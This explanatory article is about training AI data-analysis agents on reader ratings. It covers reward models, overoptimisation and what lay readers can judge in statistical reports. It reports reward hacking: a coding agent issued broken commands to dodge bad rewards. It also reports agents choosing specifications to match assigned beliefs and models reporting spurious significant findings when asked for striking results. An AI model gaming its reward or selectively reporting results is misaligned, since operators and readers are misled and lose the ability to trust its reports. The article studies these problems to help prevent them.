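# Training analysis agents on reader ratings of their published reports

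## How ratings of published reports can train an analysis agent

An analysis agent is an AI system that carries out a data analysis and writes the report with little or no human help. Some agents receive their question from a person, while others choose their own. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that forms a research question and develops it into a revised paper with no research input from people. The agents of the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich download public data, run the econometrics and write papers on economic policy. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) counted 1,000 of these papers by April 2026.

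An analysis agent's operator needs a way to tell whether its reports are improving. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* that research reports have no answer key and that paying people to assess them costs too much at scale. They use an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs, and so does APE. Published reports offer another source of judgement, because some readers leave a thumbs-up, a star score or a comment. Operators can collect these ratings cheaply and train the agent to write reports that earn better ones.

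A rating records what a reader liked, which is different from statistical quality, meaning how well the data, design and analysis support the report's conclusions. How useful ratings are for training an analysis agent depends largely on how closely the two correlate.

### One report through the loop

Suppose a city halves its bus fares, and an agent sets out to measure whether employment rose. It chooses which neighbourhoods to compare, over which years, and with which control variables and statistical model. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. The agent finds that employment rose by 2% and publishes a report with a chart. Over the next month, 4,000 people open the page and 80 of them rate it, 60 with a thumbs up and 20 with a thumbs down.

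Training needs a number to push upwards, and that number is the reward. The simplest reward here is the share of thumbs that point up, 0.75. But the operator has this figure only for reports that readers have already seen, and training runs through far more drafts than anyone would publish. So operators usually train a second model, the reward model, on past ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. A common method works from pairs. The reward model gives each output y a score r(y), and the course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025) give the formula that turns two scores into a predicted choice:

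P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two reports with equal scores have even odds of winning, and a report that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This procedure does not account for why people chose as they did. According to the slides, if raters favour long or polite outputs, the reward model will score those outputs higher too.

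The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a widely used version that compares each draft with the others written for the same prompt. Suppose the agent drafts four reports on the bus fares and the reward model gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best draft gets an "advantage" of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.14, or about 1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the best draft more likely and text like the worst less likely.

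The agent writes its next report with the updated parameters. The update is calculated the same way whatever made the best draft win, so later reports will tend to repeat it, whether it was a clear explanation of the comparison or the omission of a specification in which the effect vanished.

### From paid annotators to ordinary users

At first, raters were paid. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, about 40 screened contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, following explicit guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to a 175-billion-parameter model without it, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts.

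Recommendation systems had long trained on clicks, views and likes, and a few chatbot projects began to learn from their users in 2022 and 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the heart emojis that its users left. They argue that annotators who follow guidelines express the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines. Users have other goals and circumstances, so an operator who wants to serve them should learn from them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert likewise asks how far one can get by optimising for contractors when the aim is to satisfy users.

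Amateur feedback is noisier than professional feedback, but perhaps less so than one might fear. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a language model commented on answers to math problems in two styles, that of a professional reviewer and that of a casual user. Training on the professional comments raised accuracy from about 27% to 35.3%, while training on the casual ones raised it to 32.8%, roughly 70% as large a gain. But the same model wrote both comments at once, so its "casual users" probably understood the problems better than real ones would.

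The case for listening to users applies to only part of an analysis agent's job. Readers are the best judges of whether a report addressed a question they care about and whether they could follow it. For checking whether the standard errors are right, an annotator with a good guideline and a statistics degree may serve readers better than their own ratings do.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

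A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, such as a thumbs-up for quality. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. An overoptimised model gets better at earning the score even on new examples, but the score measures the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Later work described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) indicates that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, with smaller gains each round.

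A numerical example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows why the trouble can come late. A system can produce five outputs:

| Output | Share at the start | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score correctly ranks the three outputs that make up 96% of ordinary production. It errs on d and e, which a spot check would rarely find. At the start, true quality averages 0.31. Moderate optimisation moves probability from a to c and raises average true quality to 0.67. Stronger optimisation moves probability to d and e because they score even higher. This raises the average score to 0.92 but lowers average true quality to 0.40. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the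 same problem with three outputs, the worst of which appears only 2% of the time and earns the highest reward.

Sahoo and Shenk trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, but ignored whether the answer was correct. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%, partly because responses grew so long that they hit a length limit before reaching the answer line. Any readership would judge reports less crudely than this reward, so the size of the drop doesn't predict what reader ratings would do. The mechanism does carry over to reader ratings, because the reward gave the model no incentive to use space for an answer.

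### Four uses of the same ratings

An operator who has ratings does not have to train on them. We will compare the options using an invented running example. An agent publishes 1,000 reports, 200 of which contain a serious statistical error, and the operator does not know which 200.

The mildest use of ratings is to find faulty reports. The operator sends the 100 worst-rated reports to a statistician. A random 100 would contain about 20 faulty ones. If the worst-rated 100 contain 40, the statistician finds twice as many in the same time, and if they contain 20, little is lost. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

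There is good evidence that such complaints carry information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models repair faulty chat answers with and without a user's comment. On real conversations, a large model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the repair made with the comment had succeeded, the researchers had an AI judge choose the better answer. It picked the successful repair 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An operator who replaced users with an AI judge would have missed many of these faults. The figures for real conversations are approximate, because an AI judge also decided whether each repair had succeeded, and human checkers agreed only weakly with its decisions. With errors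 that the researchers had planted, agreement was strong and comments still helped.

The operator can also use ratings to choose how to present a report, such as which of two charts to use or how long to make the summary, after freezing the analysis and its conclusions. Readers can tell which version they were able to follow, and the choice doesn't change the estimates. The headline has to be frozen too, because readers may give higher ratings to one that overstates the finding.

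A riskier use of ratings is to compare versions of the agent. In an A/B test, the operator shows reports from different versions to randomly chosen groups of readers and keeps the version that readers prefer. That one decision affects every later report, and ratings can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days. Still, the operator uses the ratings only to choose among a few versions that people have already built and can examine.

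Training is the strongest use of the ratings, and usually the riskiest. It uses them to shape the candidates themselves. Over thousands of updates, very rare behaviors can become common, including ways of pleasing readers that nobody on the operator's side had thought of. These changes are stored in the model's parameters, which people can't read as they could a page of instructions. Once an agent has been trained to earn thumbs-ups, a thumbs-up is also weaker evidence that a report is good.

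Wahi cautions against treating this as a universal ranking, and the five-output example supports him. Drawing thousands of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, without any training, lowers true quality towards 0.10, below where the training-like method ended. In a production system he describes, automatically rewriting a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. How strongly the operator optimises for the score, and whether the system can produce outputs that the score overrates, matter as much as the method.

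### What has to hold for the loop to improve the analysis

Ratings will train an agent towards statistical quality if readers can tell good reports from bad, the readers who respond resemble those who do not, and the agent can raise its ratings only by improving its reports. If any of these conditions fails, using ratings to search for faulty reports can still work because a statistician checks the results, but training has no such check built in.

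Training on reader ratings reduces an agent's errors only if readers approve of sound reports more often than faulty ones. In the running example, suppose readers approve of 70% of the 800 sound reports and 40% of the 200 faulty ones. The approved reports then include 560 sound and 80 faulty, an error rate of 12.5% against 20% overall, so training towards them helps. If readers approve of 70% of both kinds, the error rate among approved reports is also 20%, and the ratings contain no information about errors. If errors tend to produce striking findings, and readers approve of 90% of the faulty reports but still 70% of the sound ones, the error rate among approved reports rises to 24% and training makes the agent worse.

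Readers can miss problems in an analysis when they see only the finished text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent an average of 5.45 out of 10, level with human submissions to a leading conference. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored the three agents 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. When the researchers inspected the files themselves, they found reported results that did not match the underlying output in 5% of one agent's papers and 77% of another's. Readers of a published report, like the first reviewer, usually see only the text.

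Readers who rate a report may differ from those who don't. Of the 4,000 readers of the bus-fare report, 2% left a rating. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 noticed a badly chosen comparison group. If they respond at the same 2% rate as everyone else, they supply eight of the 80 ratings. If they close the page without responding, they supply none. If the mistake angers them and a fifth respond, they supply more than half of all ratings. The reward is very different in these three cases, even though the report and its readers are the same.

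The condition that the agent can raise its ratings only by improving is the one most likely to hold when training starts and fail later, because training reinforces any other way the agent finds to raise them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a commercial example of this kind of training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. A/B tests showed modest gains, with the agent's edits persisting in users' code 2.28% more and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. But the engineers had been discarding any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because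 it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people who are trying to get something done will notice it, and each attempt becomes a bug report. The argument is persuasive for code, which tends to fail while the person who asked for it is using it. But someone who reads a false claim in a report, such as that cheaper buses raised employment by 2%, will probably never find out that it is false.

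## What lay readers can judge in a statistical report

Most readers of the bus-fare report will have no training in statistics or transport economics. A thumbs-up from one of them combines judgements about whether the text was easy to follow, whether the question mattered, whether the details about the city were right, and whether cheaper buses raised employment. Lay readers can judge some of these well and others poorly.

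### Clarity, relevance and familiar facts

Lay readers know whether a report was clear and useful to them, and they can also take in a good deal of a technical text. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, paid 405 crowd workers to read unsimplified extracts from 89 published psychology studies. In 92% of responses, the worker correctly reported how many participants the study had. The workers also had to click on the sentence that best stated the main finding. On average, 26 of a study's 50 or so readers chose the most popular sentence, compared with about seven if they had clicked at random.

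Readers disagree about what is clear. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked psychology academics and students to assess an abstract. Some thought it was excellently written, and others thought it was very badly written. An operator can reasonably average such opinions, because the aim is to write for the whole readership.

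Readers can think they have understood a report when they have not. In *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025) had 342 students read two news reports about correlations, such as one between watching television and dementia. The students answered true or false to statements like "According to the article, watching a lot of TV causes dementia", and said how confident they were. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 29 percentage points on average. A clarity rating can therefore show that a report reads smoothly, but checking whether readers took away the right message requires questions with right answers.

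Readers can also catch factual errors about things they know first-hand. Suppose the bus-fare report compares neighbourhoods with many bus riders to one with few, and a resident of the one with few knows that its largest factory closed that year. The closure could explain why employment there lagged. A statistician in another city would probably not know about it, and a thumbs-down alone would not convey it.

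Operators can ask human readers to rate a report's readability separately from the professionalism and depth of its analysis. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, has an AI judge compare each report with a baseline and score the two separately. Human readers who enjoyed a report may well give it high marks on both, though.

### Sample size and other marks of rigour

Lay readers respond more clearly to sample size than to other features that bear on statistical quality. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short fictional court cases in which a lawyer cited a study of memory. The researchers varied the number of participants in the cited study. In one experiment they also varied whether the study was preregistered, meaning that its plan was recorded in advance. In the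 other, they varied whether it was a single original study, a replication (a repeat of an earlier study) or a meta-analysis (a pooling of several studies). They ran each experiment once with about 90 lay people and once with about 90 people with doctorates. The table gives average confidence in the cited findings, out of 100.

| Feature of the cited study | Lay people | People with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
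| About 10 participants | 53 | 43 |
| About 1,000 participants | 68 | 70 |
| Preregistration not mentioned | 60 | 55 |
| Preregistered | 60 | 58 |
| Single original study | no difference by type | 57 |
| Replication | no difference by type | 62 |
| Meta-analysis | no difference by type | 64 |

The sample-size rows come from the preregistration experiment, and the other experiment showed the same pattern. Both groups trusted large studies more, but lay people trusted very small studies more than people with doctorates did. Preregistration made no clear difference to either group, and only people with doctorates placed more trust in replications and meta-analyses. Unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain these results, because everyone had read a glossary and passed a comprehension check before starting.

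It may be defensible for lay readers to ignore preregistration, since Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered psychology studies do not necessarily replicate more often than others. Ignoring replication is a more serious problem for training. If an agent repeated its bus-fare analysis with data from a second city, the report would deserve more confidence, but lay readers might not rate it any higher.

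The contrast between 10 and 1,000 participants is extreme, and each person saw both within a few minutes. Augusteijn and colleagues tested a subtler contrast. They had 687 academics and 113 students each read one abstract, which described a study with either 54 or 540 participants. The larger study scored only a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

Even if readers responded strongly to sample size, their ratings would do little to improve an analysis agent. Agents that work with public data often have thousands or millions of records, so most of their reports would satisfy readers on sample size. A large sample also does not correct a bad comparison. If neighbourhoods with many bus riders were already gaining jobs before the fare cut, a million employment records would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

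### Causes and comparisons

To judge whether cheaper fares raised employment, a reader has to consider what else could have caused the same pattern. Most people don't do this unprompted. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* (Seifert, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that gave people in restaurants short research scenarios, such as one linking video games to aggression in the playground. Of those who read that the data came from a survey, 63% drew a causal conclusion, the same rate as among those who read about a randomised experiment.

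Perrin and colleagues estimate that 70 to 75% of American adults would misread news reports like those in their study as showing causation. This is a rough figure, extrapolated from students at one university and two articles. Students with better numeracy tended to reason better about science, and those who reasoned better were less prone to the error. Both correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.3 in absolute value, so giving more weight to numerate readers' ratings would probably help only a little.

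Lay readers may notice when a comparison is missing, but they tend to accept an unfair one. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, described a psychological study to 223 adults eligible for jury service. Some heard about a sound version and others about a flawed one. Participants gave the study lower marks when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have biased it. In *Factors Influencing Willingness to Share Health Misinformation Videos on the Internet*, a survey of 148 people, spotting possible confounds was the hardest part of a science literacy test. An analysis agent can easily include some comparison group in every report, but the comparison may still be unfair in ways that readers tend to miss.

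People trained in research can still be influenced by how a study is presented. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) showed 142 people, mostly psychology researchers and doctoral students, abstracts of invented non-experimental studies. One version used "cause" to describe the link between children's early skills and later success, and the other used "predict". The data, the analysis and the closing recommendation to invest in early teaching were identical. Participants rated the design and analysis 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale when the abstract used "predict", a difference of about half a standard deviation.

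These raters' judgments are partly defensible, since claiming causation from such data is an overreach. But they were asked about the design and analysis, which had not changed, and the recommendation makes sense only if early skills cause later success. An agent trained on ratings like these could raise its score by changing a verb without changing the analysis. The researchers deliberately excluded lay people from the experiment, so it does not show whether the wording would sway them too.

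People judge studies better when asked for specific objections. Seifert and colleagues gave 97 advanced psychology students short media reports of correlational studies, including one in which students who listened to music while studying got better exam results. Almost half (48%) rated the evidence as supporting the causal claim. Their written comments were often more critical than their ratings. One student gave a study four out of five for both quality and support, then wrote that a correlational study "can't determine cause".

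The students then worked through an example that prompted them to think of rival explanations. Afterwards, the share who gave more than one valid criticism of a new study rose from 31% to 47%, and it stayed there a week later. Average ratings did not improve that day and improved only slightly after a week. The study had no control group, so practice may account for part of the gain. Still, an operator who collected only ratings would have missed most of what these students had noticed.

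Lay people can also judge evidence better when someone else points out its flaws. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors became better at telling strong scientific evidence from weak after a cross-examination that pointed out the weak study's flaws, although some earlier experiments had found no such benefit. Readers might therefore rate a report more accurately if they see an expert's criticisms beside it.

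### Errors in the reported statistics

Augusteijn and colleagues also planted a wrong p-value in about half of their abstracts. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. The faulty abstracts gave a p-value below 0.001, but the other figures in the same sentence implied one at least ten times as large, so the result looked much stronger than it was.

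The error had no detectable effect on ratings. When asked to name the three aspects that had mattered most to their assessment, only three of the 393 participants who had been shown the error identified it. They overlooked it even though they cared about such errors. In a survey straight afterwards, they gave "reporting the statistical results without errors" an average importance of about six out of seven. Most were academics, and there is little reason to expect bus passengers to do better.

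Software such as statcheck can recompute p-values from the other statistics in a report, so operators do not need readers to check them. Often only an expert with access to the code and the record of analyses can tell whether the agent chose a suitable method, or whether it tried ten and reported the most striking result.

### From short summaries to full reports

Nearly all of these experiments used abstracts, news extracts or brief summaries. A full report gives readers more chances to spot a problem, for example in a chart that contradicts the text or in a section on limitations. But it also gives them more to skim, and they aren't paid or given course credit to keep reading, as many participants in these experiments were. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A longer text doesn't guarantee better scrutiny, since Augusteijn and colleagues cite experiments in which peer reviewers missed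 even obvious errors in papers.

An experiment that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed can show that the feature can affect ratings, but not how much it matters when the topic, headline and charts also vary. The court cases and psychology abstracts also gave participants little chance to use their own knowledge, whereas many readers of the bus-fare report live in the city it describes. These experiments may therefore underestimate what readers can contribute about the facts and overestimate how closely they attend to the methods.

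### Whether a finding will hold up

Invented studies have no true answer to check a rating against. Replication projects come closer to providing one, because they repeat real studies and record whether the original finding appears again. They also provide the best evidence in favour of lay judgement. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 findings would replicate. Those who read only short descriptions of the studies were right 59% of the time, and those who also learned how strong the original evidence was reached 67%.

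Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) compared beginners with more experienced assessors in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. After structured group discussion, beginners correctly classified 69% of the claims as replicable or not, and experienced participants 61%. This is weak evidence that beginners are better, because there were only 29 replications to check against and the groups were almost equal on the study's main measure of accuracy. The beginners also had varying amounts of training in research methods, so they were probably better prepared than a typical lay reader. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that experience always improves judgement.

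The crowd workers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were much less successful. They estimated each study's probability of replicating, and their averaged forecasts predicted that all 89 studies would replicate, but only 36 did. The most likely reason for the difference is that participants in the experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues read short descriptions written by experts, while the crowd workers read the original abstracts and methods sections, without the results. The two experiments also covered different studies, which may explain part of the gap.

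If the descriptions did make the difference, a plain summary that honestly states how strong the evidence is could help readers judge better. Participants in *A very first clue on the subject*, a focus-group study of German plain-language research summaries, asked for an overall verdict on how reliable the results were. But an analysis agent normally writes its own summary, which lets it influence how well readers can judge its work. Candour may also lose it readers' trust, because some lay people in the focus groups lost trust in the summaries when they learned that bias might have affected the results.

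### What one vote reveals

Lay readers are therefore likely to approve of sound reports only slightly more often than faulty ones, if at all. In the running example, 200 of the agent's 1,000 reports contain a serious statistical error. Suppose one reader rates each report, and readers approve of 70% of the sound reports and 65% of the faulty ones.

| Vote | Sound reports | Faulty reports | Chance that a report with this vote is faulty |
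|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 0.70 × 800 = 560 | 0.65 × 200 = 130 | 130 / (560 + 130) = 18.8% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.30 × 800 = 240 | 0.35 × 200 = 70 | 70 / (240 + 70) = 22.6% |

Without a vote, a report has a 20% chance of being faulty. A statistician who checked 100 reports with a thumbs-down would find about 23 faulty ones.

More votes help because chance averages out. With 80 votes, the number the bus-fare report received, a sound report would get about 56 approvals and a faulty one about 52. Chance typically shifts either total by about four, so the two are hard to tell apart. With 1,000 votes, the expected totals are 700 and 650, and chance typically shifts them by only about 15. An operator who used 675 approvals as the cutoff would misclassify about one report in 20.

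That calculation assumes that every faulty report has a 65% approval rate. More realistically, readers can see some errors but not others. Suppose 100 of the faulty reports have a visible flaw, such as a missing comparison group, and 60% of readers approve of them. The other 100 have an unfair comparison that readers overlook, so 70% approve, the same as for sound reports. The average across all faulty reports is still 65%. With unlimited votes, the operator could identify and remove the 100 reports with visible flaws. That would leave 900 reports, of which 100 (11.1%) would be faulty. More votes could not lower this figure, because readers approve of those 100 reports at the same rate as sound ones.

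In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, readers' average forecasts were precise but uninformative. With about 50 forecasts per study, random error in each average was only about three percentage points. Every average fell between 58% and 81%, although only 40% of the studies replicated. The forecasts also did not provide a reliable ranking of the studies, which would have been possible if readers had been equally overoptimistic about every study. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was slightly negative, at −0.18, and not statistically significant. Another 50 readers per study would mainly have made the averages more precise, with little effect on how well they predicted replication.

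In training, readers' other preferences can also outweigh a small preference for sound analysis. Suppose a clearer chart raises a report's approval by 20 points and a fairer comparison raises it by five. The agent then gains four times as much from improving the chart. Readers may welcome the clearer chart, but the agent has little incentive to improve the comparison.

### Questions worth asking lay readers

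An operator can get more from lay readers by replacing a general request for approval with narrower questions. "Is the analysis sound?" is a poor basis for reward, because most lay readers cannot tell and some will penalise a report for admitting its weaknesses. These questions ask for things that readers do know or can work out:

- **"Did this report answer a question that matters to you?"** The answers can guide the agent's choice of topics. They do not bear on whether its conclusions are right.
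- **"Where did you get lost?"** This identifies a passage to rewrite, which a low clarity score does not.
- **"Which of these statements matches what the report found?"** The options might include "Halving fares raised employment" and "Employment rose more where more people take the bus". If the evidence supports only the second statement and many readers choose the first, the report needs rewording, however clear they thought it was.
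- **"Will you do anything differently after reading this?"** This measures usefulness, but the operator should read the answers alongside the comprehension question. Perrin and colleagues found that students who mistook correlation for causation were also more willing to change their behaviour and to recommend that others do so.
- **"Is anything here wrong about a place, job or organisation that you know? How do you know?"** Someone can check each answer, and one well-informed reader may be worth more than hundreds of votes.
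- **"What else could explain this result?"** A reader might mention the closed factory. The operator can send such suggestions to a statistician, who can test whether the finding survives them.

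## Analytic choices that a finished report does not show

A statistician who reads the bus-fare report can check whether the comparison is reasonable and whether the conclusion follows from the estimate, but cannot tell from the text whether the agent fitted one specification or 20. Suppose it fitted 20, varying the neighbourhoods, years and control variables, and 19 showed no clear change in employment. If the agent reports only the twentieth, every sentence in the report may be true, yet the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

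### How a search produces false positives

Suppose cheaper fares had no effect on employment at all. A test at the 5% level would still give a "significant" result 5% of the time, by chance. If the agent runs 20 independent tests, the chance that it gets at least one such false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With 100 independent tests the chance is over 99%.

Specifications fitted to the same data are rarely independent. Adding a control variable or dropping one neighbourhood usually changes the estimate only a little, so the tests tend to give the same result. If every pair of the 20 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 42%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 16%, which is less than the 23% for five independent tests. The number of specifications is therefore a poor guide to how misleading a search was unless you also know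 how much they differed.

A reader who knew about all 20 tests could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A result would then count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, but misses more real effects. Readers can't make this correction if the report mentions only one test.

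Reasonable specifications can give different answers for substantive reasons, not only by chance. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a study in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. An analyst who can try all those approaches in an afternoon can also choose among the answers.

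### Opposed beliefs, the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief could steer that choice. They gave AI agents four questions on which published research disagrees:

- Does immigration affect public support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

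For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating the opposite. On the immigration and coffee questions, the two sides disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the social media and gut bacteria questions, one side expected an effect and the other doubted there was one. Every prompt included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a result to reach. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

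In each of ten rounds, every agent fitted ten specifications, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its finding. The 160 resulting reports took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 each.

Agents with opposed beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. For immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, meaning that their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population differed by two percentage points. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers with opposed views on immigration analysed the same survey data, and the gap between them was 0.028.

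Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the original gap.

Most of the reports passed review. Another agent first checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. An AI reviewer built on a different model then passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with similar rates for the two sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31. These experts often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed only 69%, so a majority verdict does not establish that an analysis was sound. Neither the AI nor the human reviewers could have detected a selective search, because they saw only a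 summary of the chosen specification, with its variables, sample, controls and model, and not the other 99 specifications.

The design probably made the effect of belief larger than it would be in ordinary use. The instructions required every agent to try 100 specifications and reminded it of its perspective at the start of each round.

### Exploration and selection

The researchers had logged every specification, so they could see where the bias entered. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and again at the end, when they chose which result to report. Both stages contributed substantially on every question.

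Exploration can go wrong even when no single step is bad. In the logs, two agents fitted much the same simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimate, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That concern is sensible and the remedy is standard, but raising the concern only when the result was unwelcome introduced bias.

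Specifications that used the stock of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Either measure is defensible, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to the one in the report.

An operator who wants to limit this has to address both how the agent generates candidate analyses and how it chooses among them. A fixed rule for choosing the final specification would reduce selection, but the agent could still fill its list of candidates with analyses that favor one conclusion.

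### The m-value

If the alternatives are available, one can ask how unusual the reported result is among them. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). Take all the analyses that have no major methodological error, and let t be the reported result. Then:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

Suppose 1,000 acceptable analyses of the bus fares exist and 20 of them show employment rising by 2% or more. A report of a 2% rise then has an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The m-value measures how often other reasonable analyses of the same data would produce such a result, whereas a p-value measures how often chance would produce it in new data under the same analysis.

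Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so the researchers estimate the m-value with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposed beliefs, and others with none, analyse the same data many times. Software logs every specification they fit, an AI reviewer discards those with major errors, and the rest form the comparison set. For the immigration question, the reviewer kept 4,392 of about 6,000 specifications, and the whole procedure cost about $100.

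Of those estimates, 71% were negative. The middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. A reader who took one report's confidence interval to show the total uncertainty would have missed most of it.

The researchers also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the comparison set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but real differences between how people and agents work might also produce it, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

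A low m-value is a reason to look closer at a result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. The unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem properly. And if nearly every analysis of the bus fares ignores the factory that closed, a badly biased estimate will look typical. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison set. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration agent could make a previously unusual negative result look ordinary, without any change to the data or the reported analysis.

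### Beliefs, instructions and requests for a striking result

Other experiments suggest that a stated belief does not reliably influence an agent's conclusions. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models and three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often agents supported it, while encouraging them to look for support made a large difference. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most insistent prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

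Assigned beliefs may also have less effect as models improve. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

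The newer models still searched for significance when the task rewarded it. The same researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Across four recent models, the rate ranged from 54% to 98%, compared with the 5% expected from a single honest test. This result is more worrying for an operator who trains on ratings, because readers who enjoy striking findings are in effect asking agents for them.

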